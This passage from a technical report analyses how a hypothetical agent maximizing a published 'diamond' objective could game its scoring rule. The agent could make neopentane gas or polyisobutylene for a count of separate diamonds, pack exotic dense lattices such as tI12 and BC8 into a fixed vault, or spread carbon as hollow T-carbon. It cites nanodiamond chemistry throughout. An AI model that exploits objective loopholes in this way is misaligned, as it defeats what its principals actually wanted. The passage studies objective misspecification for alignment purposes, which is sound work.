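The ranking matters a great deal when the agent counts separate diamonds. One gram of carbon contains 5.0 × 10²² atoms, which the agent could use in several ways.

| Product | Separate diamonds | Counted atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Five one-carat stones | 5 | about 5.0 × 10²² |
| Adamantane | 0 | 0 |
| Tetrahedral pentamantane | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Triamantane | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
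| Neopentane | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² |

The neopentane gas scores 2 × 10²¹ times as much as the stones and would fill about 0.4 litres at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The carbon in the asteroid-sized diamond from the previous section, which would count as a single diamond, could make 1.7 × 10⁴² molecules of neopentane.

The agent could easily store neopentane, which freezes at −16.5 °C, as a solid. The forces between molecules in the solid are much weaker than covalent bonds, so each molecule would still count as a separate diamond.

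A maximizer making such small clusters would need plenty of hydrogen, since smaller pieces have more surface to cover per carbon atom. Liang, Ender and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up synthesis of molecular nanodiamond from nanographene*, found that hydrogen set the size of much larger pieces. They squeezed a flat molecule, C₉₆H₃₀, at 13 gigapascals (GPa) and 1,200 °C, and obtained diamond crystals 3 to 4 nanometres across. They explain this size by calculating that 30 hydrogens for every 96 carbons are just enough to cover spheres about 3 nanometres wide. Neopentane needs 2.4 hydrogens per carbon, almost eight times as many, but hydrogen is by far the most common element in the universe.

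The counting rule rewards small pieces, as it did with the molecular smiley faces, and the four-neighbour rule excludes only pieces with fewer than five carbons. Nobody who asked for as many diamonds as possible would accept the resulting clusters, which, unlike the asteroids in the previous section, are not made of diamond.

### A bond that chemists dispute

Unlike in neopentane, the number of counted atoms in [1.1.1]propellane (C₅H₆) depends on what "bonded" means. Its two central carbons are each bonded to the three CH₂ groups that bridge them. If the central carbons are also bonded to each other, each has four carbon neighbours and the molecule contains two counted atoms; otherwise it contains none.

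Kenneth Wiberg and a colleague reported the molecule in 1982. Its shape is unusual because all the bonds of each central carbon point towards the same side. The two central carbons are 0.160 nanometres apart, only slightly more than the 0.154 nanometres that *Deciphering Surface-Localized Structure of Nanodiamonds* gives for neighbours in diamond. Estimates of the strength of the bond between them range from 2.8 electronvolts, about three-quarters of the strength of a bond in diamond, down to zero, which would leave each central carbon with three bonds instead of four.

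Reasonable tests give different answers about whether propellane has a central bond. When counting neighbours in their simulations, Liang and colleagues treated two carbons as bonded if they were within 0.18 nanometres of each other, and propellane's central carbons are. IUPAC's description of a covalent bond requires a relatively high density of electrons between the nuclei, and experiments have found a low density between these two. Some chemists still consider it a bond, which they call a charge-shift bond because the attraction doesn't come from electrons gathered between the atoms.

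Under the published definition, a gram of carbon in the form of propellane therefore contains either 2.0 × 10²² counted atoms or none, depending on whether the disputed bond counts. If the agent counts separate diamonds, it contains 1.0 × 10²² or none. Either reading of the bond meets Yudkowsky's condition that the meaning of "bound" should create no strange maximum. An agent that counts atoms would rather make ordinary diamond, and one that counts diamonds can get the same score from neopentane without relying on the disputed bond. The second agent might still prefer propellane if hydrogen were scarce, since propellane needs half as much.

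Linking propellane molecules into a chain removes the doubt, because each central carbon bonds to a central carbon in the next molecule, and these bonds, 0.148 nanometres long, are not in dispute. Except at the ends of the chain, two in every five carbons count. An agent counting atoms would therefore get a secure 40% of the maximum, but one counting diamonds would lose almost everything because the whole chain is one piece.

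### How small a real diamond can be

One might try to exclude gases by finding the smallest size at which carbon is diamond in the ordinary sense, but several kinds of evidence from chemistry and physics give different sizes.

Very small diamonds can be more stable than graphite because of their surfaces, but estimates of the size at which this happens differ. *Mechanical Milling* gives 3 to 5 nanometres. *Size-Dependent Thermal Stability and Optical Properties of Ultra-Small Nanodiamonds* (Ekimov, Shiryaev and colleagues, 2022) lists conflicting predictions. In one, diamond is more stable than graphite below 6 nanometres, in another below 20, and in a third only between 1.9 and 5.2.

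Ekimov and colleagues then heated diamond grains in a vacuum. Those averaging 1.4 nanometres began turning into graphite-like carbon at 800 °C, and those averaging 3.4 nanometres at 1,000 °C. After further heating to 1,150 °C, an electron microscope still showed diamond in the sample with larger grains but none in the sample with smaller grains. Ekimov's team concluded that diamonds below 2 nanometres do not have the extra resistance to heat that some researchers had proposed.

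The experiment measured how easily diamond changes, so it does not establish which form has less energy. If a tiny diamond had less energy than any graphite-like form, it should not tend to change while isolated. But the grains in the powder were touching, so they could have lowered their energy by merging. The case for storing diamond as widely separated dust therefore remains open, but it looks weaker than one would conclude from a single established figure.

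Nanodiamonds also behave differently at the smallest sizes. Stehlik, Belsky and colleagues (2025), in *Transition in morphology and properties in bottom-up HPHT nanodiamonds synthesized from chloroadamantane*, studied seven samples averaging 1.2 to 4.6 nanometres in size. X-rays and scattered laser light showed the diamond structure even in the smallest. But the samples below 2 nanometres mixed poorly with water and well with chloroform, as an oily organic substance would, while the 4.6-nanometre sample did the opposite. Under the microscope, the smallest samples looked like stacks of thin plates instead of separate crystals.

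They also heated two samples in air at 400 °C for half an hour. The 2.6-nanometre diamonds kept their structure, but the 1.2-nanometre ones turned into disordered graphite-like carbon. Stehlik and colleagues conclude that only the particles above 2 nanometres are true nanodiamonds, and call the smaller ones a form of "molecular diamond". The boundary may depend partly on how they prepared the samples. An earlier analysis of the same samples suggested that the plates are only 0.55 nanometres thick, and Stehlik and colleagues cite other work in which diamond crystals with oxidized surfaces survived down to 1 nanometre.

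Physicists also recognize diamond by its colour centres, defects that glow in characteristic colours. Each consists of a foreign atom next to an empty place in the lattice. Diamond grains from a meteorite that are 1.6 nanometres across, with about 400 carbon atoms, can hold a stable centre with silicon as the foreign atom. The more familiar nitrogen centre seems to need a larger diamond. *Integrated Single Photon Emitters* (2020) cites the first direct observation of one in separate 5-nanometre diamonds, and a different set of samples in which the smallest diamond with one was about 8 nanometres across.

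Liang and colleagues also made silicon and germanium centres by mixing another compound into their starting material. Their evidence doesn't lower the limit, because the added compound disrupted the mechanism that fixed the size of their pure crystals at 3 to 4 nanometres.

A colour centre lowers the score under the published definition. Its foreign atom and vacancy take up two sites that carbon could have filled, and the six carbons around them each lose a carbon neighbour. An agent counting atoms would avoid these defects, even though a physicist might take them as evidence that a tiny grain is diamond.

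The table shows how many diamonds the agent could make from one gram of carbon if its definition required each of these features. It treats every piece as a sphere with diamond's normal density and ignores hydrogen.

| Required feature | Smallest size | Carbon atoms per piece | Diamonds per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond structure visible to X-rays | 1.2 nm | 160 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Silicon colour centre | 1.6 nm | 380 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
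| Behaves like larger nanodiamonds | 2 nm | 740 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Nitrogen colour centre | 5 nm | 11,500 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |

These are only the smallest sizes that researchers examined or reported, so the real limits could be lower. The choice of defining feature changes the score by a factor of about 70. Whichever feature is used, the agent would make dust as fine as the definition permits, and even the strictest definition gives about 10¹⁸ times as many diamonds as cutting gemstones would.

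### Molecules that chemists call diamonds

Chemists who work with still smaller molecules sometimes call them diamond too. According to *The Adamantaneland Revisited*, chemists first isolated diamondoids from petroleum in 1933 and had synthesized adamantane by 1957 and triamantane by 1966. Larger diamondoids were so hard to synthesize that attempts ended in the 1980s. Petroleum remained the practical source, partly because diamondoids survive temperatures of 400 to 450 °C, which break down most of the other compounds in it.

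Dahl, Moldowan and colleagues reported isolating one of these larger molecules in *Isolation and Structural Proof of the Large Diamond Molecule, Cyclohexamantane (C26H30)*. They suggested that it could be thought of as a nanometre-sized diamond of about 10⁻²¹ carats, because hydrogen can also cover the surface of an ordinary diamond. The molecule's mass works out at 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ carats. Neopentane's works out at 6 × 10⁻²² carats, but there is no sign that chemists would call it a diamond.

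Cyclohexamantane has 26 carbons, far fewer than the roughly 740 in a 2-nanometre sphere, the smallest size Stehlik and colleagues would count as diamond. Dahl and colleagues were comparing skeletons and surfaces, whereas Stehlik and colleagues were comparing how powders behave.

Experiments by Park and colleagues offer some support for drawing the line at triamantane, the first in the series to contain a counted atom. They squeezed the three smallest diamondoids between the tips of two diamonds and heated them with a laser. At about 20 GPa, triamantane turned into diamond at 900 kelvin (about 630 °C). At any given pressure, it needed a lower temperature than adamantane or diamantane. It also formed diamond fastest, after 14 microseconds, compared with 16 for adamantane and 19 for diamantane.

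Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the quaternary carbon and the CH groups around it. Once the hydrogen has gone, two triamantane skeletons can form a new cubic diamond cage without breaking any carbon–carbon bonds. Two skeletons of either smaller molecule can form only a hexagonal diamond cage, and the cubic structure needs at least three to start. The four-neighbour rule thus happens to select an atom that helps a molecule grow into diamond.

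But a molecule can turn into diamond easily without already being diamond. *Nanodiamond synthesis from adamantane by electron-beam driven C–H activation at 100 K* (2025) reports that an electron beam turned adamantane, which has no counted atoms, into cubic diamonds 2 to 4 nanometres wide after tens of seconds at 100 kelvin. Jiarui Fu, Takayuki Nakamuro and Eiichi Nakamura published the work in *Science* that September, according to the University of Tokyo. The flat molecule that Liang and colleagues used also had no counted atoms, and its carbons started in a graphite-like sheet.

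### One molecule of water

Philosophers have argued about a similar question, whether a single molecule of H₂O is water. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in lakes and rivers, which turned out to be H₂O. If being H₂O is enough to be water, then a single molecule is water.

Some philosophers of chemistry, including Robin Hendry, prefer to say that water is what many H₂O molecules form when they interact. In a glass of water, molecules constantly make and break weak bonds with their neighbours, and a few split into charged fragments. Water's boiling point and its ability to wet a surface depend on these interactions, so a lone molecule has neither property.

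The second view fits Stehlik and colleagues' evidence fairly well, because their smallest samples had diamond's structure but lacked some of the behaviour of larger nanodiamonds. It also gives a good reason to reject neopentane. Diamond is hard because a network of bonds runs through the whole piece, and neopentane is a gas, with no such network between its molecules.

The first view is harder to apply to diamond than to water. One molecule is the obvious candidate for the smallest sample of water, but a diamond is a single huge molecule with no smaller repeating molecule inside it. The smallest unit could be an atom with its four neighbours, which would make neopentane a diamond and exclude adamantane, or a ten-carbon cage, which would do the reverse. Anyone who thinks structure alone makes something diamond still has to say how much of the structure is enough.

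### Where one diamond ends

This question doesn't arise under the published definition, which scores atoms one at a time and so needs no rule for which atoms belong to the same piece. Counting separate diamonds requires such a rule, for example the one used so far, which treats everything joined by covalent bonds as one piece.

Another equally natural rule defines a diamond as a cluster of counted atoms bonded to one another, with any other carbon between two clusters separating them. Under this rule, neopentane is no longer the best choice. In polyisobutylene, a rubbery polymer found in chewing gum, one in every four carbons is quaternary, and no two quaternary carbons are bonded to each other, so each counts as a separate diamond. A gram of carbon in this form would contain 1.25 × 10²² diamonds, a quarter more than in neopentane.

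The limit under this rule is higher still. To keep its clusters separate and as small as possible, the agent would surround each counted atom with four uncounted carbons. An uncounted carbon can have at most three carbon neighbours, so it can bond to at most three counted atoms. The agent therefore needs at least four uncounted carbons for every three counted ones, so there can be at most three diamonds per seven carbons, or 2.1 × 10²² per gram. It is unclear whether chemists could build a network that reaches this limit with room for all its hydrogen.

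It is also unclear what counts as one diamond in larger pieces. The specks that Park and colleagues made from triamantane contained grains from about 54 nanometres to a few micrometres wide. A cubic micrometre of the finest material would contain about 6,000 diamonds if the agent counted each grain, but it might be a single diamond if the agent counted everything joined by covalent bonds as one. A minimum-size clause would have the same problem, because its effect would depend on whether it applied to each grain or to the whole bonded piece.

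## The densest lattices

An agent scored on the number of separate diamonds divides its carbon into the smallest pieces that qualify, while an agent scored on atoms per unit volume packs its carbon as tightly as it can. Someone could set the density goal by accident, for example by asking for as much diamond as a vault of fixed size will hold. The score is then the number of atoms in the vault that count as diamond, and the hundreds of four-connected networks that tied when the agent had a fixed stock of carbon no longer tie.

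The fixed size of the vault matters because density alone is a ratio. A grain of dust can be as dense as a planet, so an agent scored only on density could stop after making one grain. Calculations in this section without a cited source use published crystal data and standard constants.

### A search scored by density

Physicists have run almost exactly this search on a computer. In 2011 diamond had more atoms per unit volume than any other known material, although theorists had proposed one or two denser forms of carbon. Zhu, Oganov and colleagues (2011), in *Denser than diamond*, looked for others with USPEX, an evolutionary program that generates candidate crystal structures, ranks them, makes new candidates from the best ones and repeats.

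USPEX normally ranks crystals by enthalpy, which is energy plus pressure times volume. Ignoring the effects of heat, the crystal with the lowest enthalpy is the most stable at a given pressure. *Metastable Carbon at Extreme Conditions* (2022) describes a typical run, which ends once the same crystal has ranked first for ten generations. Zhu and colleagues ran USPEX on carbon alone and ranked the crystals by density instead of enthalpy.

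The search was run at zero pressure, with up to 12 atoms in the repeating unit. Before scoring a crystal, the program adjusted its size and the positions of its atoms until the forces balanced. Without this step, the program could have raised the density indefinitely by shrinking the crystal. The search did not use diamond as a target or require each atom to have four neighbours.

The search rediscovered diamond, hexagonal diamond and a structure called BC8, and it also found two unknown crystals denser than all three. These are hP3, a hexagonal crystal with three atoms in its repeating unit, and tI12, a tetragonal crystal with twelve. The team added a third dense crystal, tP12, by copying the structure of a known form of germanium. Every atom in hP3, tI12 and tP12 has four carbon neighbours, so a vault filled with any of them would be full of atoms that count as diamond under the definition.

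*Evolutionary search for novel superhard materials* (2011) reports an earlier, similar search that used USPEX to look for the hardest material instead of the densest, and found that diamond was the hardest form of carbon. A search through mixtures of carbon and nitrogen also ended at pure carbon in the diamond structure. Searching for hardness and searching for density therefore lead to different crystals.

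In the text of their 2011 paper, Zhu and colleagues state that hP3 and tI12 are 3.2% denser than diamond. Their table gives volumes per atom of 5.70 cubic ångströms for diamond, 5.49 for hP3 and 5.48 for tI12, which makes them 3.8% and 4.0% denser. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.) This report uses the table's figures because they agree with the published dimensions of the crystals. For hP3, the repeating unit has a volume of (√3/2) × 2.605² × 2.801 = 16.46 cubic ångströms, or 5.49 for each of its three atoms.

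| Network | Atoms per cubic centimetre | Density compared with diamond | Energy above diamond (eV per atom) | Calculated hardness (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.75 × 10²³ | – | 0 | 94.3 |
| tP12 | 1.77 × 10²³ | +1.1% | 0.88 | 88.3 |
| BC8 | 1.79 × 10²³ | +1.8% | 0.70 | 88.8 |
| hP3 | 1.82 × 10²³ | +3.8% | 1.11 | 87.6 |
| tI12 | 1.82 × 10²³ | +4.0% | 1.14 | 87.2 |

The university's press release, *Researchers predict material 'denser than diamond'* (2011), described all three new forms as more than 3% denser than diamond, but that figure is too high for tP12.

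### Longer bonds, denser crystal

hP3 is denser than diamond even though its bonds are longer, averaging 0.160 nanometres compared with 0.1545. This is because each atom in hP3 has more neighbours just beyond the four it is bonded to: 14, at distances from 0.227 to 0.260 nanometres, compared with 12 in diamond, all 0.252 nanometres away.

In diamond, each atom's four bonds are all 109.5° apart. In the published coordinates for hP3, two of the six angles between an atom's bonds are close to 109°, two are 132°, and two are about 90°. Each narrow angle brings the atoms at the ends of its two bonds closer together.

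The bent bonds also let separate parts of the network lie closer together. Eight of the 14 atoms are two bonds away from the central atom, like second neighbours in diamond. The other six are three or four bonds away, but four of them are only 0.244 nanometres from the central atom in a straight line. In diamond, the nearest atom three bonds away is at 0.296 nanometres.

None of this affects whether an atom counts, because the four-neighbour rule doesn't restrict bond angles or the distance between unbonded atoms. A density score therefore favours the densest packing the rule allows.

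Carbon atoms in hP3 occupy the positions that silicon atoms have in β-quartz, a high-temperature form of quartz. Cristobalite, another form of silica, corresponds to diamond in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues point out that quartz is 13.7% denser than cristobalite. In *Superhard sp3 carbon allotropes with odd and even ring topologies* (2012), simulated searches for carbon structures produced cubic diamond when the repeating unit had two atoms and the quartz network when it had three. According to *Evolution from quartz (qtz) to diamond (dia) carbon allotropes* (2023), most other carbon structures are less dense than diamond, which makes quartz-type carbon an exception.

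### Four per cent more atoms

A cubic metre of diamond weighs about 3,520 kilograms. The same volume of tI12 would contain about 140 kilograms more carbon. It would also store 1.14 eV more per atom than diamond, or 33 billion joules (about 9,300 kilowatt-hours) in total, on top of any energy wasted in manufacturing.

Nobody has made any of the three new crystals. High energy alone doesn't rule them out, since amorphous carbon exists at 0.70 to 0.99 eV per atom above diamond. Zhu and colleagues also calculated the crystals' vibrations and found none that would make them fall apart, so they might last a long time once made. The team suggested making them by compressing amorphous carbon with a shock wave or by growing them from a gas on a suitable surface.

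The owner of the vault might be happy with hP3. It has a smaller band gap than diamond but would probably be colourless. It would bend and spread light more strongly than diamond, so a cut stone should sparkle more, and it would be slightly harder to compress. A mineralogist would still object to calling it diamond, because IUPAC's definition requires a cubic crystal.

Different hardness models give different values for hP3, the quartz-type carbon, and there is no sample to test. The 2011 model put it about 7% below diamond because its longer bonds are weaker, even though it packs more of them into each unit of volume. Matar cites a hardness of about 100 GPa, above the 2011 figure for diamond, and a density of 3.67 grams per cubic centimetre. That density is 4.3% above diamond's measured value, which fits the 2011 table better than the 2011 text.

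### Later candidates

Since 2011, researchers have proposed other dense networks, mostly by copying the structures of other elements or modifying known crystals. In *Ab initio prediction of superdense tetragonal and monoclinic polymorphs of carbon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) calculated the properties of carbon in four structures associated with silicon after tiny laser-driven explosions. All four have 32 atoms in the repeating unit and four neighbours for every atom. The carbon versions would be 1.1% to 1.2% denser than diamond.

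The best of these four has about 0.79 eV per atom more energy than diamond. Li and colleagues also found that hP3 and tI12 have much higher enthalpy than their own candidates at every pressure they checked. An agent with limited energy might therefore choose one of the newer networks, or BC8, which by the same calculations is denser and lower in energy than any of those networks. An agent that cared only about the number of atoms in the vault would still make tI12.

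Another paper called *Denser than diamond* (May 2025) describes two more candidates. Both have 12 atoms in the repeating unit, and calculations suggest that they are mechanically stable and at least as hard as diamond. One has its atoms connected in the same pattern as cubic diamond, with only the bond lengths and angles different, so even a rule that specified diamond's entire pattern of bonds would admit it. *Original mechanism of transformation from soft metallic (sp2/sp3) C12* (2025) describes another 12-atom form as ultra-dense, derived from a soft metallic carbon in which only some atoms have four neighbours.

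Zhu and colleagues concluded that hP3 and tI12 are the densest possible forms of carbon at ordinary pressure. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they searched only repeating units of up to 12 atoms. Larger units allow far more arrangements, and a computer search of this kind doesn't prove that no denser form exists.

### Squeezing ordinary diamond

The 2011 search held the pressure at zero, but an agent filling a vault can compress the contents. How much this raises diamond's density depends on its resistance to compression. With the figures in the 2011 table, the Birch–Murnaghan equation, a standard formula for solids under pressure, gives a 4% increase in density at about 18 GPa, or 180,000 atmospheres.

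Ordinary diamond at 18 GPa would therefore hold as many counted atoms as uncompressed tI12. Compressing it stores only about 0.012 eV per atom, roughly a hundredth of what tI12 stores, and diamond is also the stable form of carbon at that pressure. But the vault's walls would have to withstand the pressure for as long as the vault was in use, and thick walls might take up space that more diamond could have filled.

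An agent that wanted the highest possible score would also compress the densest network available. According to Zhu and colleagues, hP3 and tI12 remain denser than the other structures in their study up to 400 GPa. Above that pressure, BC8 and a closely related structure become denser.

### BC8

Each atom in BC8 has four neighbours, as in diamond, but the tetrahedron they form is distorted, with one short bond and three longer ones. The name stands for a body-centred cubic crystal with eight atoms in its smallest repeating unit. *Superdiamond observed for the first time, say Chinese researchers* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) reports that scientists at General Electric first found the structure in the early 1960s, in silicon they had squeezed and released. Germanium also forms BC8 when treated this way.

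Carbon needs far more pressure. *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase* (Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier calculations that diamond is the most stable form of carbon up to 1.1 terapascals (TPa), and BC8 from there to 2.3 TPa. One terapascal is 1,000 GPa, or about ten million atmospheres. The paper's own simulations put the transition at 1.05 TPa at absolute zero. *Crystal structure prediction using ab initio evolutionary techniques* (2009) had already reported that a USPEX search, which ranked structures by enthalpy, found diamond and BC8 nearly equal at 1 TPa, and that both survived to the end of the run.

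High pressure favours BC8 because it is denser than diamond. At 1 TPa, a small reduction in volume lowers the pressure-times-volume term of the enthalpy enough to offset the extra energy of the distorted bonds.

BC8 may not form even where it is more stable than diamond, because an energy barrier of about 2 eV separates the two crystals. Diamond persisted at 2 TPa in experiments that raised the pressure gradually, which keeps the carbon relatively cool. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues simulated millions of atoms to find a way around the barrier. In their simulations, solid diamond had to melt, at least in places, before BC8 could crystallize from the liquid.

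Diamond made of tiny grains melted more easily because melting started at the boundaries between the grains. In these simulations, this diamond produced BC8 only above 1.6 TPa, while liquid carbon cooled below its freezing point produced BC8 from 1.2 TPa.

Martoňák, Galitskiy and colleagues (2025), in *From diamond to BC8 to simple cubic and back*, found a similar route in flawless crystals, using a method that speeds up transitions too slow to simulate directly. At 1.5 TPa and 4,000 kelvin, small disordered droplets kept forming and turning back into diamond. Once a droplet reached about 350 atoms, BC8 formed inside it and spread through the crystal.

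### Two laser experiments in 2026

Two groups tested this region of pressure and temperature within a few months of each other. They got different results, largely because they brought the carbon to those conditions by different paths.

The first group, led by Marius Millot at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published its results in *Nature Physics* in August. *Scientists Melted a Diamond* (Starr, 2026) reports that the researchers used laser pulses to send shock waves through small diamond samples at pressures of 0.6 to 1.8 TPa. They took X-ray measurements while each sample was under pressure, for about a billionth of a second. Diamond's X-ray signal weakened as the pressure rose and then disappeared, but no signal from another crystal replaced it. Diamond remained cubic until it melted, at about 7,300 kelvin and 1 TPa.

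Millot thinks a single shock ends too quickly for the atoms to rearrange, so the carbon stays "trapped" as diamond. The results also count against an earlier interpretation of experiments at Sandia National Laboratories as evidence that BC8 appears before melting.

*Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first direct identification of BC8 carbon. The team also fired a laser at diamond, but used a shock that started above 1.1 TPa and weakened as it travelled. The initial shock melted the carbon. As the pressure fell, the liquid passed through conditions in which BC8 is the stable solid, and some of it froze into a BC8 crystal.

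Millot's steady shocks reached this region from the solid side, heating diamond until it melted without letting the liquid refreeze. Sun and colleagues reached it from the liquid side, where the atoms could move freely enough to form a new crystal. The fading of the shock may not explain everything, since *Diamond’s extreme melting point could unlock more fusion energy*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that seven of the Livermore shots also used weakening shocks. The samples also differed, as the Livermore diamond consisted of microscopic crystals, while the Chinese team used single ones.

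The evidence for BC8 comes from two laser shots. Powdered or fine-grained samples produce rings in an X-ray image, which mainly give the distances between layers of atoms. A single crystal produces separate spots, and the angles between them provide a second test of the structure. The team matched twelve spots to BC8 in one shot and seven in the other. In each shot, three spots fitted a single crystal orientation, with an average error of 1.6° in the first and 0.5° in the second. Some spots could not have come from a perfect diamond crystal.

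The result calls for some caution because the pressure fell from about 1.2 to 0.8 TPa during the X-ray exposure, so the image mixed different conditions. The spacings also fitted a slightly distorted lattice better than a perfectly cubic one, and the researchers could not say exactly why. Still, the two shots gave almost the same density, with a combined value of 7.19 ± 0.45 grams per cubic centimetre.

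That is twice the density of ordinary diamond, but very little of the increase comes from the new structure. Extrapolating the formula for compressed diamond to 900 GPa, well beyond its reliable range, gives about 1.9 times the normal density with no change of structure. This much compression would store around 4.6 eV per atom, more than half the energy needed to separate diamond into single atoms.

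An agent might try to make BC8 under pressure and then release the pressure. Martoňák and colleagues also simulated this. At 100 GPa and 3,000 kelvin, BC8 changed into a mixture of cubic and hexagonal diamond in less than a nanosecond. At room temperature and zero pressure, it survived the whole five-nanosecond simulation. Even if BC8 survived indefinitely at zero pressure, it would be only 1.8% denser than diamond, and tI12 would fit more carbon into the vault.

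### Six neighbours

Under enough pressure, carbon atoms have too many neighbours. In simple cubic carbon, where the atoms sit at the corners of stacked cubes, each has six nearest neighbours. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues cite calculations in which BC8 stops being the most stable structure at 2.3 TPa, with simple cubic among the forms that replace it. Martoňák and colleagues put the start of simple cubic carbon at 3 TPa.

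Simple cubic carbon can form at lower pressures because its structure is so simple. In simulations by Martoňák and colleagues, diamond at 2.1 TPa turned into simple cubic carbon at 2,500 to 4,000 kelvin, and into BC8 only at 4,500 kelvin or more. When they lowered the pressure on simple cubic carbon to 1.5 TPa, it changed first into a previously unknown structure with four neighbours per atom and then into BC8.

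If the whole vault became simple cubic, it would hold more carbon than before, but the agent's score would fall to zero because the rule requires exactly four carbon neighbours. If the rule required at least four, simple cubic carbon would qualify as long as its atoms still counted as bonded, and the agent would keep increasing the pressure. With "exactly four", the best it can do is compress a four-connected network as far as possible without changing the number of neighbours. By the same rough formula, BC8 at 2.3 TPa would be roughly two and a half times as dense as ordinary diamond.

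The same limit applies to liquid carbon at lower pressures. Above about 500 GPa, the liquid is denser than diamond because its atoms have more than four neighbours on average. Nuclear News' *New measurement of diamond phase change could mean increased ICF energy gain* (2026) explains that solid diamond floats in it, as ice floats in water. A density score without the four-neighbour rule would rank the liquid above diamond.

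The limit also caps the useful size of a diamond planet. Under the published definition, an agent with an extremely long horizon had a reason to build planets, since their weight would keep the diamond from turning into graphite. Suppose the pressure at the centre of a cold carbon planet is 2.3 TPa. The equation dP/dr = −Gmρ/r², where m is the mass inside radius r and ρ is the density there, gives the pressure elsewhere. If carbon throughout the planet resists compression as diamond does, the pressure reaches zero about 18,000 kilometres from the centre. Such a planet would have almost three times the Earth's radius and about 25 times its mass. The core of a much larger planet would be carbon that scored nothing.

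### White dwarfs

The densest crystals containing carbon are probably inside white dwarfs, the remains of stars like the Sun. A typical white dwarf is mostly carbon and oxygen, with a density of around a million grams per cubic centimetre. Its core solidifies as it cools. In 2004 newspapers described one such star, BPM 37093, as a diamond of ten billion trillion trillion carats.

Any carbon nucleus in the star counts as a carbon atom under Yudkowsky's definition. But at a million grams per cubic centimetre, neighbouring nuclei are about 0.003 nanometres apart, roughly 50 times closer than in diamond. Even the innermost electrons of an ordinary carbon atom take up more space than that. The electrons no longer belong to particular atoms or pairs of atoms, so there are no covalent bonds. The nuclei form a crystal because they repel one another and settle as far apart as the pressure allows.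 Each has eight nearest neighbours, some of which are oxygen.

If the agent's score were the number of carbon nuclei per unit volume, the agent would seek matter like this, which is nearly 300,000 times denser than diamond. But the published definition requires covalent bonds, which this matter lacks, so Lucy's carbon is raw material that earns nothing until someone removes it from the star and turns it into diamond.

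## Stretched and hollow lattices

An agent scored on how much space it fills with diamond spreads its carbon as thinly as the four-neighbour rule allows, unlike an agent scored on density. Every atom must still be a counted atom, and a crystal's volume includes the gaps between its atoms. Figures without a named source are again new calculations from published crystal data and standard constants.

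### A tetrahedron in place of each atom

The best-known hollow network is T-carbon, which Sheng, Yan and colleagues (2011) predicted from calculations in *T-Carbon*. They took the idea from methane and tetrahedrane, which has a tetrahedron of four carbons in place of methane's single carbon atom. They replaced every atom of diamond with such a tetrahedron, its four corners pointing along the original atom's four bonds.

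An atom in T-carbon has four neighbours, three in its own tetrahedron and one in the next, so it counts. The tetrahedra sit exactly where the atoms sit in diamond, so the crystal keeps diamond's full symmetry (Fd-3m). T-carbon would therefore meet even the parts of IUPAC's definition that require a cubic crystal of a particular symmetry class. Whether its bonds are "tetrahedral" is arguable, because the four neighbours are very unevenly arranged around each atom.

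| | Diamond | T-carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the repeating cube (nm) | 0.3566 | 0.752 |
| Atoms in that cube | 8 | 32 |
| Bond lengths (nm) | 0.1544 | 0.1502 within a tetrahedron, 0.1417 between two |
| Angles between bonds | 109.5° | 60° and about 145° |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 3.52 | 1.50 |

T-carbon's repeating cube has 9.4 times the volume of diamond's but only four times as many atoms, so the same amount of carbon takes up about 2.3 times the space. The extra space is in large gaps between the tetrahedra, since all of T-carbon's bonds are shorter than diamond's. The dense crystal hP3 shows the opposite pattern, with longer bonds and tighter packing than diamond.

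Sheng and colleagues' figures put T-carbon's energy 1.19 eV per atom above diamond's. Esser, Esser and colleagues (2017) calculated almost the same difference, 113 kilojoules per mole or 1.17 eV per atom, in *Bonding Analyses of Unconventional Carbon Allotropes*. That is slightly more than the difference for tI12, the densest network in the previous section. A gram of T-carbon would store about 9.4 kilojoules more than a gram of diamond, roughly twice the energy that a gram of TNT releases.

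Esser and colleagues attribute the lattice's high energy to its 60° angles, which prevent the electrons from forming four good bonds. The bonds between tetrahedra are 49% stronger than those within them, but some electrons occupy states that weaken these stronger bonds. None of the established forms of carbon that the team examined had electrons in such states.

Calculated vibrations show no instability in T-carbon at low temperature. But when it was heated in a simulation described in *T-carbon* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each tetrahedron opened into a bent square at about 500 kelvin (227 °C). Each atom in the resulting crystal has only three neighbours and would score nothing.

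T-carbon would be a poor substitute for diamond. Sheng and colleagues calculated a hardness of 61 GPa, about a third below diamond's, but Yi and colleagues cite a later study with an estimate below 10 GPa. The first estimate used a formula meant for crystals with evenly distributed bonds, and T-carbon's bonds are unevenly distributed. Its thermal conductivity would also be about one-sixtieth of diamond's.

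### The laboratory samples

Six years after the prediction, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported the first samples in *Pseudo-topotactic conversion of carbon nanotubes to T-carbon nanowires under picosecond laser irradiation* (2017). They stirred half a milligram of carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of graphene, into methanol and fired a laser at the mixture for an hour, in pulses lasting ten trillionths of a second. The liquid turned clear. Under an electron microscope, they found solid wires among leftover nanotubes and shapeless carbon. The wires averaged 12 nanometres thick, like the original tubes. The rows of atoms in the images had the spacings and angles of a cubic crystal, and the way the wires absorbed energy from the electron beam suggested that their bonds were mostly diamond-like.

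The paper reports weak points in its identification. The wires did not survive the intense beam that electron diffraction requires, so the researchers computed the diffraction patterns from microscope images. They took the optical spectra from the crude product, not from separated wires.

The crystal is also larger than predicted. Its repeating cube measured 0.780 nanometres across, which makes it 3.7% wider and 12% greater in volume. The 2017 paper treats this as consistent with the prediction, but the method Sheng and colleagues used had given diamond's width to within 0.03%, so such a large error for T-carbon would be surprising. The shapeless coating on the wires might have strained them, however.

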